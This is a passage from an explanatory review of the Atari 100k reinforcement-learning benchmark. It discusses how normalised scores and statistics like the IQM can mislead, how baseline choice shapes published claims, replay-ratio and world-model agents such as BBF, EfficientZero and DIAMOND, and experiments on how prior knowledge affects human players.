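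World records are also a flawed standard. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that records are not directly comparable with agents' scores. Agents usually have to stop after half an hour, while people attempting records do not. Record holders have also practised for far longer than two hours. Their scores show how well a person can eventually play, so they are the right comparison for a claim of superhuman skill. The tester is the better reference for sample efficiency, even though one person's results are a weak basis for a scale.

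### How one game can inflate the mean

The gap between the random-play score and the human tester's score varies widely from game to game. In Krull it is only 1,067 points, so an agent that scores a few thousand gets a very high normalised score. The table shows an imaginary agent on eight of the 26 games, using the real reference scores listed by Lu and colleagues.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Imaginary agent | Normalised score |
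|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 100 | 0.00 |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 900 | 0.10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 1,600 | 0.19 |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 37,187.5 | 16,000 | 0.39 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 258.5 | 22,736.3 | 14,000 | 0.61 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 10 | 0.87 |
| Krull | 1,598 | 2,665.5 | 8,000 | 6.00 |

The agent loses to the tester in seven games out of eight, but its mean score is 1.02, slightly above the tester's level. Without Krull, the mean falls to 0.31.

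The median, 0.29, is the average of the two middle scores, for Ms. Pac-Man and Battle Zone. Krull's score can't distort it, but real improvements can also leave it unchanged. For example, the median would stay the same if the agent learned to make five crossings in Freeway. Fan adds that researchers can raise a median by tuning their agent for the games near the middle.

### Statistics that use more of the results

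Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In the example, that leaves the four games from Alien to Kung-Fu Master, and the IQM is 0.32. With five crossings in Freeway, the IQM would rise to 0.34. In practice, researchers pool the individual runs before they trim. With five runs on each of 26 games, they have 130 scores and drop the lowest 32 and the highest 32.

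This kind of average suits Atari results because a few runs often score far above the others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives this reason for avoiding the mean, and uses the IQM to compare agents on altered versions of the games. The usual margin of error for a mean also assumes fairly symmetrical results without extreme values.

However, an agent can have a respectable IQM and still be hopeless at sparse-reward games, because the IQM leaves out the bottom quarter of runs. A run that earns nothing in Freeway or only the first 100 points in Private Eye will normally be in that quarter.

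The optimality gap keeps such failures in view. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, with any score above 1 counted as no shortfall:

optimality gap = average of max(0, 1 − normalised score)

The imaginary agent scores 0.60 on this measure, where lower is better. Freeway and Private Eye have the largest shortfalls in the table, about 1 each, and Krull has none. The measure's drawback is that it ignores improvement beyond the tester's level.

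A performance profile replaces the single number with a curve showing the share of runs that scored above each threshold. With one run per game, the imaginary agent scores above 0.1 in five of the eight games, above 0.5 in three and above 1 in one. An agent whose curve is higher than another's everywhere did better at every threshold, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on whether one cares more about avoiding failures or about high scores.

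JEDI and DIAMOND show such a crossing. Their mean normalised scores are almost the same, at 1.450 and 1.459, but JEDI tends to do better in the games where DIAMOND does badly. Because of this difference, Lim and colleagues also calculated a form of harmonic mean, which gives low scores much more weight. JEDI scores 0.377 on this measure and DIAMOND 0.319. Since the measure was added because of the difference, JEDI's higher score is better read as showing where it gains than as independent evidence that it is the better agent.

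Each of these figures comes from a handful of runs, and bootstrap intervals estimate how much it would vary with another handful. Suppose an agent's five Freeway runs score 0, 0, 0, 32 and 33. A program draws five scores at random from these, with repeats allowed, so one draw might be 0, 32, 32, 0 and 33. It does the same for every other game and calculates the IQM of all the drawn scores. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. When two agents' intervals overlap a lot, the runs don't show which agent is better. The method can't account for outcomes that never occurred in the runs, so if all five Freeway runs had scored 0, every Freeway draw would contain only zeros.

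### What 100 runs per game showed

To find out how much this uncertainty had affected published claims, Agarwal and colleagues ran five agents 100 times on each of the 26 games, for 13,000 runs in total. Two of the agents, DER and OTR, are versions of Rainbow adjusted to learn from fewer interactions. DrQ trains on slightly shifted copies of each screen, and CURL and SPR add a learning task to improve how the network represents images.

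The original papers used between 5 and 20 runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of that size from their 100 runs and calculated the median each time. These medians varied so much that a single published median was a poor guide to which agent was better. Some of the published medians were also well above or below the median from all 100 runs.

They traced part of the problem to how runs were scored. The normal rule is to test the agent at the end of training, but the papers on CURL and another agent, SUNRISE, used rules that involve taking a maximum, such as the best score from several tests. This favours an agent whose scores fluctuate. If ten tests vary by about 0.1 around the agent's true level, the best will be about 0.15 too high on average.

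CURL had appeared to beat DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER came out far above CURL's published result. Their own runs also strongly favoured DER. Much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage over DER also came from the scoring rule. Mismatched scoring rules are a more serious problem than wide error bars, because more runs would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

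### Whether rankings carry over from large budgets to small ones

Korkmaz raises a different objection, about the choice of baseline agents. Papers on Atari 100k usually compared a new agent with Rainbow or one of its variants, because Rainbow had done well with 200 million frames. That choice assumes that an algorithm that does well with many frames also does well with few.

Korkmaz argues that this can fail because a more flexible model needs more data. The mathematical argument concerns agents that estimate action values as a weighted sum of d features. An earlier theorem gives the best regret that such an agent can guarantee over K episodes. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, it is

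d√K + √d × I × K

The first term is the regret from learning d weights. The second comes from I, the error that remains because the features can't represent the values exactly, and it grows steadily with every episode. Suppose a small model has 10 features and loses 0.1 per episode through poor fit, while a large one has 100 features and loses 0.01. After 40,000 episodes, the upper limits on regret are 6,000 for the small model and 20,400 for the large one. The limits are equal at a million episodes, and after 100 million they are 10.1 million for the small model and 2 million for the large one. Korkmaz proves that such reversals can occur for suitable values of d and I.

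The theorem shows that rankings can reverse, but not that they do for any particular pair of Atari agents. It covers weighted sums of fixed features rather than neural networks, and it compares the worst cases in two families of problems rather than two algorithms on the same game.

A second argument applies more directly to C51, the part of Rainbow that predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns instead of only the average return. If the average values of two actions differ by ε, an error of size ε in one of the predicted distributions can reverse their ranking. Learning a distribution over k outcomes to that accuracy takes about k/ε² samples. With 51 outcomes and an ε of 0.01, that is 510,000 samples, about five times the Atari 100k budget. A neural network shares what it learns between similar screens, so the real requirement may be much lower.

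Korkmaz then trained seven older algorithms on Atari 100k. The dueling network, published in 2016, estimates how good a state is separately from how much better each action is than the others. Like C51, QRDQN and IQN predict distributions. The last column shows the level that an algorithm exceeds in about four fifths of the games.

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
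| DQN | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.034 |
| Dueling network | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.027 |
| QRDQN | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.009 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.027 |

The dueling network has by far the highest median, but the DrQ paper did not include it as a baseline. DrQ adds shifted images to a dueling network. The paper reported a median 82 per cent higher than DER's, but according to Korkmaz the gain over a plain dueling network is only 11 per cent. When Korkmaz used the DrQ results from Agarwal and colleagues instead of the published ones, the plain dueling network was 15 per cent ahead.

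Percentages of such small numbers can mislead. Korkmaz's figures imply medians of about 0.14 for DER, 0.23 for the dueling network and 0.26 for DrQ as published, or 0.20 for DrQ as rerun. The two DrQ medians differ by about 0.06, twice the published DrQ's lead over the dueling network. It is unclear, then, whether shifted images helped on this benchmark, and the claim of an 82 per cent gain depended heavily on the choice of baseline.

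The case against C51 is weaker. C51 has a slightly higher mean score than the dueling network, and Double Q-learning has a higher mean than both. The dueling network has a higher median than C51, but the medians depend on only two of the 26 games. Its 20th percentile is also higher. Korkmaz ran the older algorithms with the settings from the DrQ paper, which keeps the comparison with DrQ fair but may have put C51 at a disadvantage, because those settings were meant for a dueling network.

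Tuning can change a ranking on this benchmark. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for a million steps rather than 100,000, and SimPLe beat it in almost every game. Other researchers then adjusted Rainbow for 100,000 steps. In the final version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that each of two adjusted versions beat SimPLe in 13 of the 26 games and lost in the other 13.

Korkmaz concludes that the assumption about rankings led a whole line of research to incorrect conclusions. The results cast doubt on claims from around 2019 to 2021, when typical medians were between 0.1 and 0.3 and a stronger baseline could eliminate a reported gain. They matter less for the newest agents, because JEDI's mean of 1.45 is about five times the dueling network's 0.29, and a badly chosen baseline can't explain a difference that large.

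They also do not undermine the benchmark as a test of what an agent can learn in two hours, since agents tested under the same rules can be compared without assuming anything about longer training. But they make it unsafe to predict a long run from a short one. Kaiser and colleagues had found the same thing with SimPLe, which was well ahead of PPO after 100,000 steps, but PPO had caught up by 500,000 steps.

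## What agents learn from 100,000 steps

Every agent on Atari 100k gets the same two hours of play, so most of the progress has come from learning more from each step. Some researchers train the agent more often on its stored play. Others train a network to predict the game and let the agent practise on the predictions. Both approaches have produced agents with an interquartile mean (IQM) score of about 1, the human tester's level, up from about 0.2 in 2019.

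### Training more often on stored play

The replay ratio is the number of learning updates an agent makes per step in the game. DQN's is 0.25, or one update every four steps, and each update uses 32 transitions. With updates of that size, an agent that stores every transition uses each one 8 times on average at a ratio of 0.25, 32 times at 1 and 256 times at 8. Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), from 2019, beat the methods of the time using Rainbow's algorithm with different settings, including a ratio of 1 instead of 0.25.

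Raising the ratio further soon does harm, partly because the extra updates use early transitions much more than later ones. The replay buffer starts almost empty, so the first transitions fill most of the early updates. At a ratio of 8, an agent that samples its buffer uniformly draws a transition from step t about 256 × ln(100,000/t) times by the end of the run. This is about 1,180 times for a transition from step 1,000 and 27 times for one from step 90,000. The network therefore trains most on transitions collected when the agent was acting almost at random.

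Nikishin and colleagues showed in 2022 that deep reinforcement learning networks tend to overfit to this early experience and so learn less from what comes later. Their remedy, the network reset, periodically re-initialises the last layers of the network without interrupting the game or clearing the replay buffer. The new layers then train on early and late play together. The agent plays worse for a while after each reset, but it can relearn quickly from the buffer.

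An agent can also learn from transitions that bring no reward. SPR (2021), short for self-predictive representations, does this by training the network to predict its own summary of future screens from the current screen and the actions that follow. SR-SPR (2023) combines SPR with resets, which allowed D'Oro and colleagues to raise the replay ratio to 16 without a loss in performance. The IQM rose from 0.337 for SPR to 0.631 for SR-SPR.

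### BBF: a larger network on the same data

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, asked whether a much larger network could also learn from so little play. When they simply enlarged SR-SPR's network, its performance collapsed. Their own agent, BBF, has a 15-layer network instead of DQN's three convolutional layers, with each layer four times its usual width. It runs at a replay ratio of 8 and changes SR-SPR in several ways to make the larger network work:

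- Resets are stronger. SR-SPR fully re-initialises the last layers and moves the earlier, convolutional layers 20 per cent of the way towards random values. BBF moves them 50 per cent of the way. If a weight is 0.9 and its random target is 0.1, SR-SPR changes it to 0.74 and BBF to 0.5.
- The number of real rewards in each training target falls from ten to three over the 10,000 updates after a reset. Long targets carry credit back quickly but are less accurate in the end, so the agent uses them while the new layers know little and then switches to shorter ones.
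- The discount rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over the same 10,000 updates. At 0.97, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 5 per cent of its value. At 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away does.
- Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual screens.

Resets happen every 40,000 updates. At a ratio of 8 updates per step, that is every 5,000 steps, or five and a half minutes of play, so the agent goes through about 20 cycles in its two hours.

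BBF's IQM was 1.045, averaged over 50 runs per game. A run took about ten hours on half of one graphics processor.

Schwarzer and colleagues removed the parts of BBF one at a time to find out which mattered, running each variant 15 times. The IQM fell when they removed the resets, the self-prediction or the weight decay, and when they held the target length or the discount constant. Weight decay helped more at a replay ratio of 8 than at 2, as one would expect if it limits overfitting. With BBF's larger network, a target network became essential at every replay ratio, although earlier agents for Atari 100k had often done without one and SR-SPR gained only a little from it. Because the parts depend on one another, the tests show that BBF needs each of them but not how much each contributes to the total gain.

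Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF's IQM was about 0.45 higher than SR-SPR's at every replay ratio they tried. A larger network and more frequent training therefore seem to help separately, although the researchers had not expected such a constant difference and could not explain it.

### Harder tests for BBF

Because a design tuned on 26 games might work only on those games, Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF's components on 29 other Atari games at a replay ratio of 2. Most of the components helped even more there than on the original 26. They also ran the full agent on all 55 games with sticky actions. The 29 additional games were much harder for BBF, but they were harder for DQN too, and sticky actions made little difference. After 100,000 steps, BBF roughly matched what DQN achieved with 500 times as much play. The comparison uses IQMs, so BBF could match DQN overall and still score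 nothing in the hardest quarter of the games.

"Bigger, Better, Faster" proposes the 55 games with sticky actions as the new standard test and suggests matching Rainbow's final score within two hours of play as the next target. It also recommends testing agents with other numbers of steps. After a million steps at a replay ratio of 2, BBF reached the score Rainbow has after 20 million. SR-SPR's lead over SPR, however, had faded by a million steps. For researchers with few processors, the paper suggests runs of 20,000 to 50,000 steps, which are long enough to separate good agents from weak ones.

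### Five networks instead of one

In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) tried to reduce the errors in BBF's value estimates. Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is often too high. If two actions are both worth 1.0 and the network estimates them at 0.8 and 1.3, the target uses 1.3. Averaging the estimates of several networks reduces this overestimation. With five networks whose errors are independent, the typical error is smaller by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

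The MeanQ-BBF agent trains five BBF networks and averages their estimates both to choose actions and to calculate targets. Each network has its own replay buffer and its own self-prediction task, which helps keep their errors independent. At a replay ratio of 2, with five runs per game, the IQM was 0.96 for MeanQ-BBF and 0.84 for BBF. A single BBF network about as large as all five together scored only 0.72, so the gain came from combining separate networks rather than from adding weights.

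MeanQ-BBF did at least as well as BBF in 15 of the 26 games. Its average score in Up N Down rose from 8,038 to 20,607, but in Breakout it fell from 342 to 187.

The five networks took about eight times as much computation as BBF. Raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 takes about four times as much, and Schwarzer and colleagues had already reached an IQM of 1.045 that way. More frequent updates therefore seem a better use of a fixed amount of computing power, though the two results come from separate studies. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to improve at a higher replay ratio too, but they did not have the processors to test this.

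### SimPLe: practice in a predicted game

A world model is a network that predicts what the game will do next, and an agent can use it as a practice version of the game. SimPLe, the agent that came with the Atari 100k budget in 2019, is a simple example. Its model takes the last four screens and an action, and outputs the next screen and the reward. Training repeats three stages 15 times:

1. The agent plays 6,400 steps of the real game, and the program stores them.
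2. The world model trains on all the real play so far.
3. The agent practises inside the model, using PPO.

The third stage takes 800,000 simulated steps in most rounds and two or three times as many in a few, including the last, for a total of 15.2 million.

Prediction errors build up because the model uses each prediction as input for the next. If each predicted step had a 99 per cent chance of being essentially right, 61 per cent of 50-step sequences would contain no mistake, but only 37 per cent of 100-step sequences would. Kaiser and colleagues therefore restarted the simulation every 50 steps from a screen the agent had seen in the real game. Each sequence leaves out rewards after the 50th step, so the program adds its estimate of the value of the last state. Sequences of 25 steps worked about as well as 50, and sequences of 100 were slightly worse. In the undersea shooting game Seaquest,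 1,000-step sequences that always began at the start of the game gave much worse results.

Some of the model's mistakes were harmless. In Pong, the ball occasionally split in two, but the agent still learned to play. Other mistakes removed something essential, such as the bullets in Battle Zone, which are so small that they tended to vanish from the predicted screens.

The model took about 32 milliseconds to produce a step, while the real emulator takes about 0.4 milliseconds, so practising in the model was about 80 times slower than playing the game. This makes it a poor way to learn Atari quickly, but it could be worthwhile where real steps are slow or expensive.

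### Tree search and compact predictions

EfficientZero, from 2021, uses its world model to choose moves during play. It compresses the current screen into a set of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state and reward, rather than the next screen, for each action it considers. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible futures by repeatedly following a promising sequence of actions through the model, estimating the value of the state at the end, and updating the values of the actions that led there. After many passes, it plays an action that the search favoured. It also trains the policy to match the search results, so the next search starts from better guesses.

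EfficientZero's IQM of 1.020 was the first to reach the human tester's level on this benchmark, though it came from only three runs per game. Each run took about eight and a half hours on four graphics processors and 512 CPU cores. Its successor, EfficientZero V2 (2024), extends the method to tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints.

Schwarzer and colleagues point out that EfficientZero has much in common with BBF, which uses no world model for planning or practice. Both use very similar objectives to train the network to predict its own future summaries. EfficientZero's replay ratio is only 1.2, but each update uses eight times as many examples as BBF's, so the two agents do about the same amount of training per step of play. These shared features may explain their similar IQMs as much as the search does.

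DreamerV3 (2023) also predicts latent states but, like SimPLe, trains its policy on simulated play. It starts from moments of real play in the replay buffer and simulates short sequences of actions, latent states and rewards. The policy trains only on these sequences, while the model trains on the real play.

### World models from 2023 to 2026

Later agents mostly differ in how they represent the screen and predict the next one. IRIS (2023) converts each screen into a short list of symbols and predicts the next symbols with a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models. DIAMOND (2024) predicts full images by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. Predicting every pixel preserves small details but is slow. JEDI (2026) applies diffusion to latent states, which cut training from 98 hours to 38 on the same type of processor.

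JEDI's IQM of 0.688 is higher than DIAMOND's 0.641, but Lim and colleagues obtained it by choosing the better of two batch sizes for each game. With the same batch size for every game, JEDI scores 0.609 or 0.618, depending on the size, slightly below DIAMOND. The clearer advance is that JEDI performs about as well as DIAMOND with far less computation.

Simulus (2025) also predicts symbols. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran it with five runs per game, got an IQM of 0.913, and then added a second prediction task. A program marks a pixel as an "event" when its brightness changes in a way its recent values do not explain, for example when a ball arrives there. The world model has to predict where the events will be, and its errors on unchanged parts of the screen count for less. If a large part of the screen changes at once, as when the player enters a new scene,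 the program suspends the event task and treats all pixels equally.

With event prediction, the IQM rose to 1.004 and the mean from 1.609 to 1.818. More than half of the increase in the mean comes from Breakout, where the average score rose from 153 to 237. The IQM is less sensitive to any single game, so its rise is better evidence of a general improvement, although the result is still uncertain with five runs per game. Peng and colleagues describe it as the first superhuman IQM for a model-based agent. Their claim holds only because they exclude agents that search ahead, such as EfficientZero, which reached 1.020 in 2021.

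The table's figures for DreamerV3, DIAMOND and JEDI come from Lim and colleagues, those for both versions of Simulus from Peng and colleagues, and the rest from Schwarzer and colleagues.

| Agent | Main idea | IQM | Mean | Games above the human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER, 2019 | Rainbow with a higher replay ratio | 0.183 | 0.350 | 2 |
| DrQ, 2020 (adjusted settings) | shifted copies of each screen | 0.280 | 0.465 | 3 |
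| SPR, 2021 | self-prediction | 0.337 | 0.616 | 6 |
| SR-SPR, 2023 | self-prediction and resets | 0.631 | 1.272 | 9 |
| BBF, 2023 | larger network, stronger resets | 1.045 | 2.247 | 12 |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | tree search in a world model | 1.020 | 1.945 | 14 |
| IRIS, 2023 | practice in predicted symbols | 0.501 | 1.046 | 9 |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | practice in latent states | 0.504 | 1.134 | 9 |
| DIAMOND, 2024 | practice in predicted images | 0.641 | 1.459 | 11 |
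| JEDI, 2026 | diffusion in latent states | 0.688 | 1.450 | 11 |
| Simulus, 2025 | practice in predicted symbols | 0.913 | 1.609 | 12 |
| Simulus with events, 2026 | the same, plus event prediction | 1.004 | 1.818 | 12 |

No agent from 2025 or 2026 in the table has a higher IQM than BBF. Small differences between rows mean little, because the same agent's score varies from paper to paper. DreamerV3's mean score is 1.13 in the table and 1.15 in the rerun that Peng and colleagues report. *NASDAQ* (2026), which compares several agents that learn without simulated practice, quotes 1.25 from DreamerV3's own paper. The range of 0.12 is more than half the gain that Simulus got from event prediction.

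### How good the practice games are

With a perfect model of the game, an agent could practice without limit and take no more steps in the real game, but actual models are far from perfect. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that inaccurate models can limit the value of simulated play, and cite *Stealing That Free Lunch*, a 2025 paper by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil on the limits of this kind of training.

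Lu and colleagues measured the problem directly in Pong. They trained five agents in the usual way and froze each agent's final world model. They then used that agent's own learning method to train a new policy from scratch, entirely inside the frozen model, and tested the policy in the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
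|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five original agents won easily, but every new policy lost heavily, and STORM's won no points. When Lu and colleagues let a separately trained Pong player control the models, they saw balls disappear, reverse in mid-air or pass the paddle incorrectly. They repeated the frozen-model test on all 26 games with every agent except DIAMOND, which would have needed too much computation. The new policies scored lower than the original agents in 22 to 26 games, depending on the agent. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern is too consistent to be mainly luck.

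An agent can learn to win at Pong from a model in which the ball disappears. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the model only has to be right about situations close to the agent's current play. As the policy changes, the agent collects new real play, and training the model on it corrects the mistakes that matter at that moment. A policy that starts from scratch in a frozen model gets no such corrections. To test this explanation, they froze the models partway through normal training and let the policy continue learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER slightly so, but Simulus did not, and STORM showed no clear trend. Continual correction is therefore only part of the explanation.

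They also checked whether a better model leads to a better policy. During model training, they added a penalty for errors in the pixels that show the ball, averaged over those pixels so that the ball's small size no longer reduced its weight in training. With the same 100,000 steps of recorded play, policies trained in the DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER and Simulus models scored 6 to 12 points higher. STORM's score stayed at −21, because its main fault was that the simulated paddle did not respond properly to actions. The best average score was still only −1.0. Model errors evidently lower these policies' scores a lot, and predicting the ball better removes only some of those errors. The method also requires knowing in advance that the ball is what matters.

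### Results game by game

BBF beat the human tester in 12 of the 26 games, and EfficientZero did so in 14. Both beat the tester in ten games, including Breakout, Boxing, Pong and Krull. The table gives normalised scores for eight games, where 1 is the tester's level.

| Game | BBF | EfficientZero | JEDI | Simulus with events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12.81 | 14.32 | 5.34 | 8.15 |
| Demon Attack | 7.25 | 7.07 | 1.04 | 2.71 |
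| Pong | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Q*bert | 0.32 | 1.07 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Alien | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Seaquest | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Freeway | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 1.09 |
| Private Eye | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agents do best in games where points come often and soon after the action that earns them. In Breakout, the average score rose from 9 for DER to 371 for BBF. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it fell from 73 to 41. Kaiser and colleagues had already found that SimPLe's model did poorly on this game, because the whole picture changes when the player moves to another scene.

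Frequent rewards are not enough, however. None of the agents in the two tables beats the tester in Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye or Seaquest, and only Private Eye is on the usual hard-exploration list. In Seaquest, all four agents score many times more than random play but reach only 2 or 3 per cent of the tester's level. MEME, which also learns by trial and error, passed the tester in all of these games within 390 million frames. Two hours of play may not give an agent enough experience of the later, harder parts of a game, which it sees only after it has learned to survive the early ones.

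Freeway is different because an agent that crosses the road once can usually learn to do it many times. Lim and colleagues list average scores of 31 for IRIS and 33 for DIAMOND, but zero for DreamerV3 and STORM. JEDI averages 6.3 over five runs, which is what one successful run and four scores of zero would produce. Kaiser and colleagues report that SimPLe failed in some runs. In one, the chicken walked to the second lane and stood there until a car hit it. The researchers think the policy became too predictable too early, so the agent collected little varied data and the model never learned what lay further up the road.

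DER, SPR and BBF, which do not train on simulated experience, all have average scores between 19 and 26 in Freeway, possibly because an untrained value network tends to rate the same action highest on similar screens. Freeway has only three actions, and if the highest-rated one is "up", the chicken keeps walking. A policy that chooses randomly at every step makes much slower progress through the traffic.

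### Making the model optimistic

World models can also be used to encourage exploration. In the tabular theory, an agent searches efficiently if it assumes that untried actions are good. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, build a mild form of this assumption into the model. During simulated practice they add a term to the model's training loss:

−α Σ A log p(s′ | s, a)

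Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability the model gives to the next state, and A is the advantage, or how much better the simulated outcome was than the agent's value estimate. If an outcome was better than expected, training makes the model slightly more likely to predict it again. The agent then tries to reach that outcome in the real game. If it does not happen there, training on the new data corrects the model. The weight α has to be small, and they used 0.0001. With α at 0.1, the agent performed badly on a simulated pole-balancing task with sparse rewards.

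Over ten runs per game, the mean normalised score rose from 0.97 for DreamerV3 to 1.53 for the optimistic version. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for 97 per cent of that increase, and neither has sparse rewards. In Krull, the mean score rose from 8,320 to 16,816 but the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few exceptional runs produced the gain. In Up N Down, the median rose too, from 14,185 to 51,325, which makes that improvement more convincing.

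The effect on sparse rewards was small. In Private Eye, the average rose from 894 to 1,676 points, or from about 1 to 2 per cent of the tester's level, but the median stayed at 100 because some runs found a later reward and at least half did not. In Freeway, both versions of DreamerV3 scored zero in all three averages that Mete and colleagues report. An optimistic version of STORM averaged 6.38 in Freeway over five runs, compared with zero for the original, but one successful run would be enough to explain this.

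The method's dependence on earlier rewards may be the reason. The extra term strengthens predictions that lead to better outcomes than expected, but a model trained without any rewards has no basis for predicting one. It then rates all simulated outcomes about equally, so the term has little effect. A visit-count bonus avoids this problem because it depends on how often the agent has visited a state, not on the score. Mete and colleagues also ran longer tests of 40 million samples, in which the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 in Private Eye but only reached the same score sooner in Montezuma's Revenge.

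### Before the first reward

In Montezuma's Revenge, which is not part of Atari 100k, random play picks up the first key about once every few hundred thousand steps. At one key per 300,000 steps, 72 per cent of 100,000-step runs would contain no key, and these methods would have no reward to reuse or to build into a world model. In the other 28 per cent, reuse could help a great deal. If an agent picked up the key halfway through the run, about 180 updates would include that transition at a replay ratio of 8, compared with five or six at DQN's ratio of 0.25.

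Kaiser and colleagues chose games that agents could already learn, so Atari 100k mainly tests the second situation, in which the stored play already contains rewards and the agent has to learn as much as possible from them. The rise in IQM from 0.183 to 1.045 is therefore strong evidence that earlier agents could have learned much more from their data. It provides very little evidence about how many steps an agent needs to find a reward that random play almost never reaches.

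## Experiments that vary what the player already knows

An agent with no prior knowledge has to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge by chance, while a person can see that the ladders lead down to it. If such knowledge explains why people learn faster than agents, preventing people from using it should slow their learning, and giving it to agents should help them learn faster.

### People learning Atari games in minutes

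*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) reports how people learned Atari games they had never played. The players, recruited online, knew only that the arrow keys and space bar controlled the game. Each played one of four games for at least 15 minutes and could earn a bonus for high scores.

People beat random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes they matched DeepMind's tester, who had practised for two hours, in Frostbite, Venture and Stargunner, and were approaching that level in Amidar. In all four games, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score that Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, had after 25 million frames, or 115 hours of play.

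The comparison with the tester somewhat overstates how well these players did, because their learning curves show each person's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average. The researchers also point out that people come to the game with a working visual system, which the agent has to learn from scratch.

The same study then varied what players knew before their first game of Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo.

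| Preparation | Players | Average score in first game | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| None, and the animals on the screen are blurred | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watching a good player for 86 seconds | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Reading the original manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Both the video and the manual helped a great deal. Players without them needed about five minutes of practice, or about 4,500 steps, to reach scores of around 1,000. Written rules therefore save a person some time but cannot explain a gap of more than a hundred hours.

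Blurring made no detectable difference, and Tsividis and colleagues argue that knowledge about specific things such as birds and fish matters little. Some of that knowledge is even wrong in Frostbite, where birds can push a person around. But the test was mild, since players could still recognise the water, the ice floes and the igloo. The intervals are also wide enough to include a moderate effect.

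### Hiding what the objects are

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, hid much more. They built a platform game whose exploration problem resembles that of Montezuma's Revenge. The player must avoid spikes and a pink enemy, fetch a key and take it to a door, and the only reward comes at the door. They then altered the game in various ways, keeping its layout and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

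| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background texture hides where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Background texture, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
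| Plain blocks, hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Players in the original game seem to have worked out the order of events just by looking. Nearly all of them went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players went to the key first.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general knowledge, such as the idea that distinct objects are worth visiting, matters more than knowing what keys and ladders are for. The times in the table support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, because the version with decoys also hides what the objects mean. Hiding the meaning alone raised the time from 1.8 to 4.3 minutes, a factor of 2.4, and adding the decoys multiplied it by a further 1.8. By this measure, knowing what the objects are for mattered at least as much as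 the general knowledge.

With all the visual clues hidden, people took 11 times as long as in the original game. The true figure may be higher, because many players gave up before finishing and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others going.

The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so people and an agent were compared on a smaller one. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when it was redrawn to hide what things were. An agent with a curiosity bonus, a form of novelty reward, needed about 4 million actions for either version. In further tests on the smaller game, hiding the objects' meaning, the objects themselves or the places to walk made no significant difference to the agent.

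The agent did need nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Its convolutional network applies the same visual filters everywhere on the screen, so even an agent that learns "from scratch" effectively starts with the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. The evidence for the agent is weaker than the evidence for people, because each result averages five successful runs and leaves out the failed ones.

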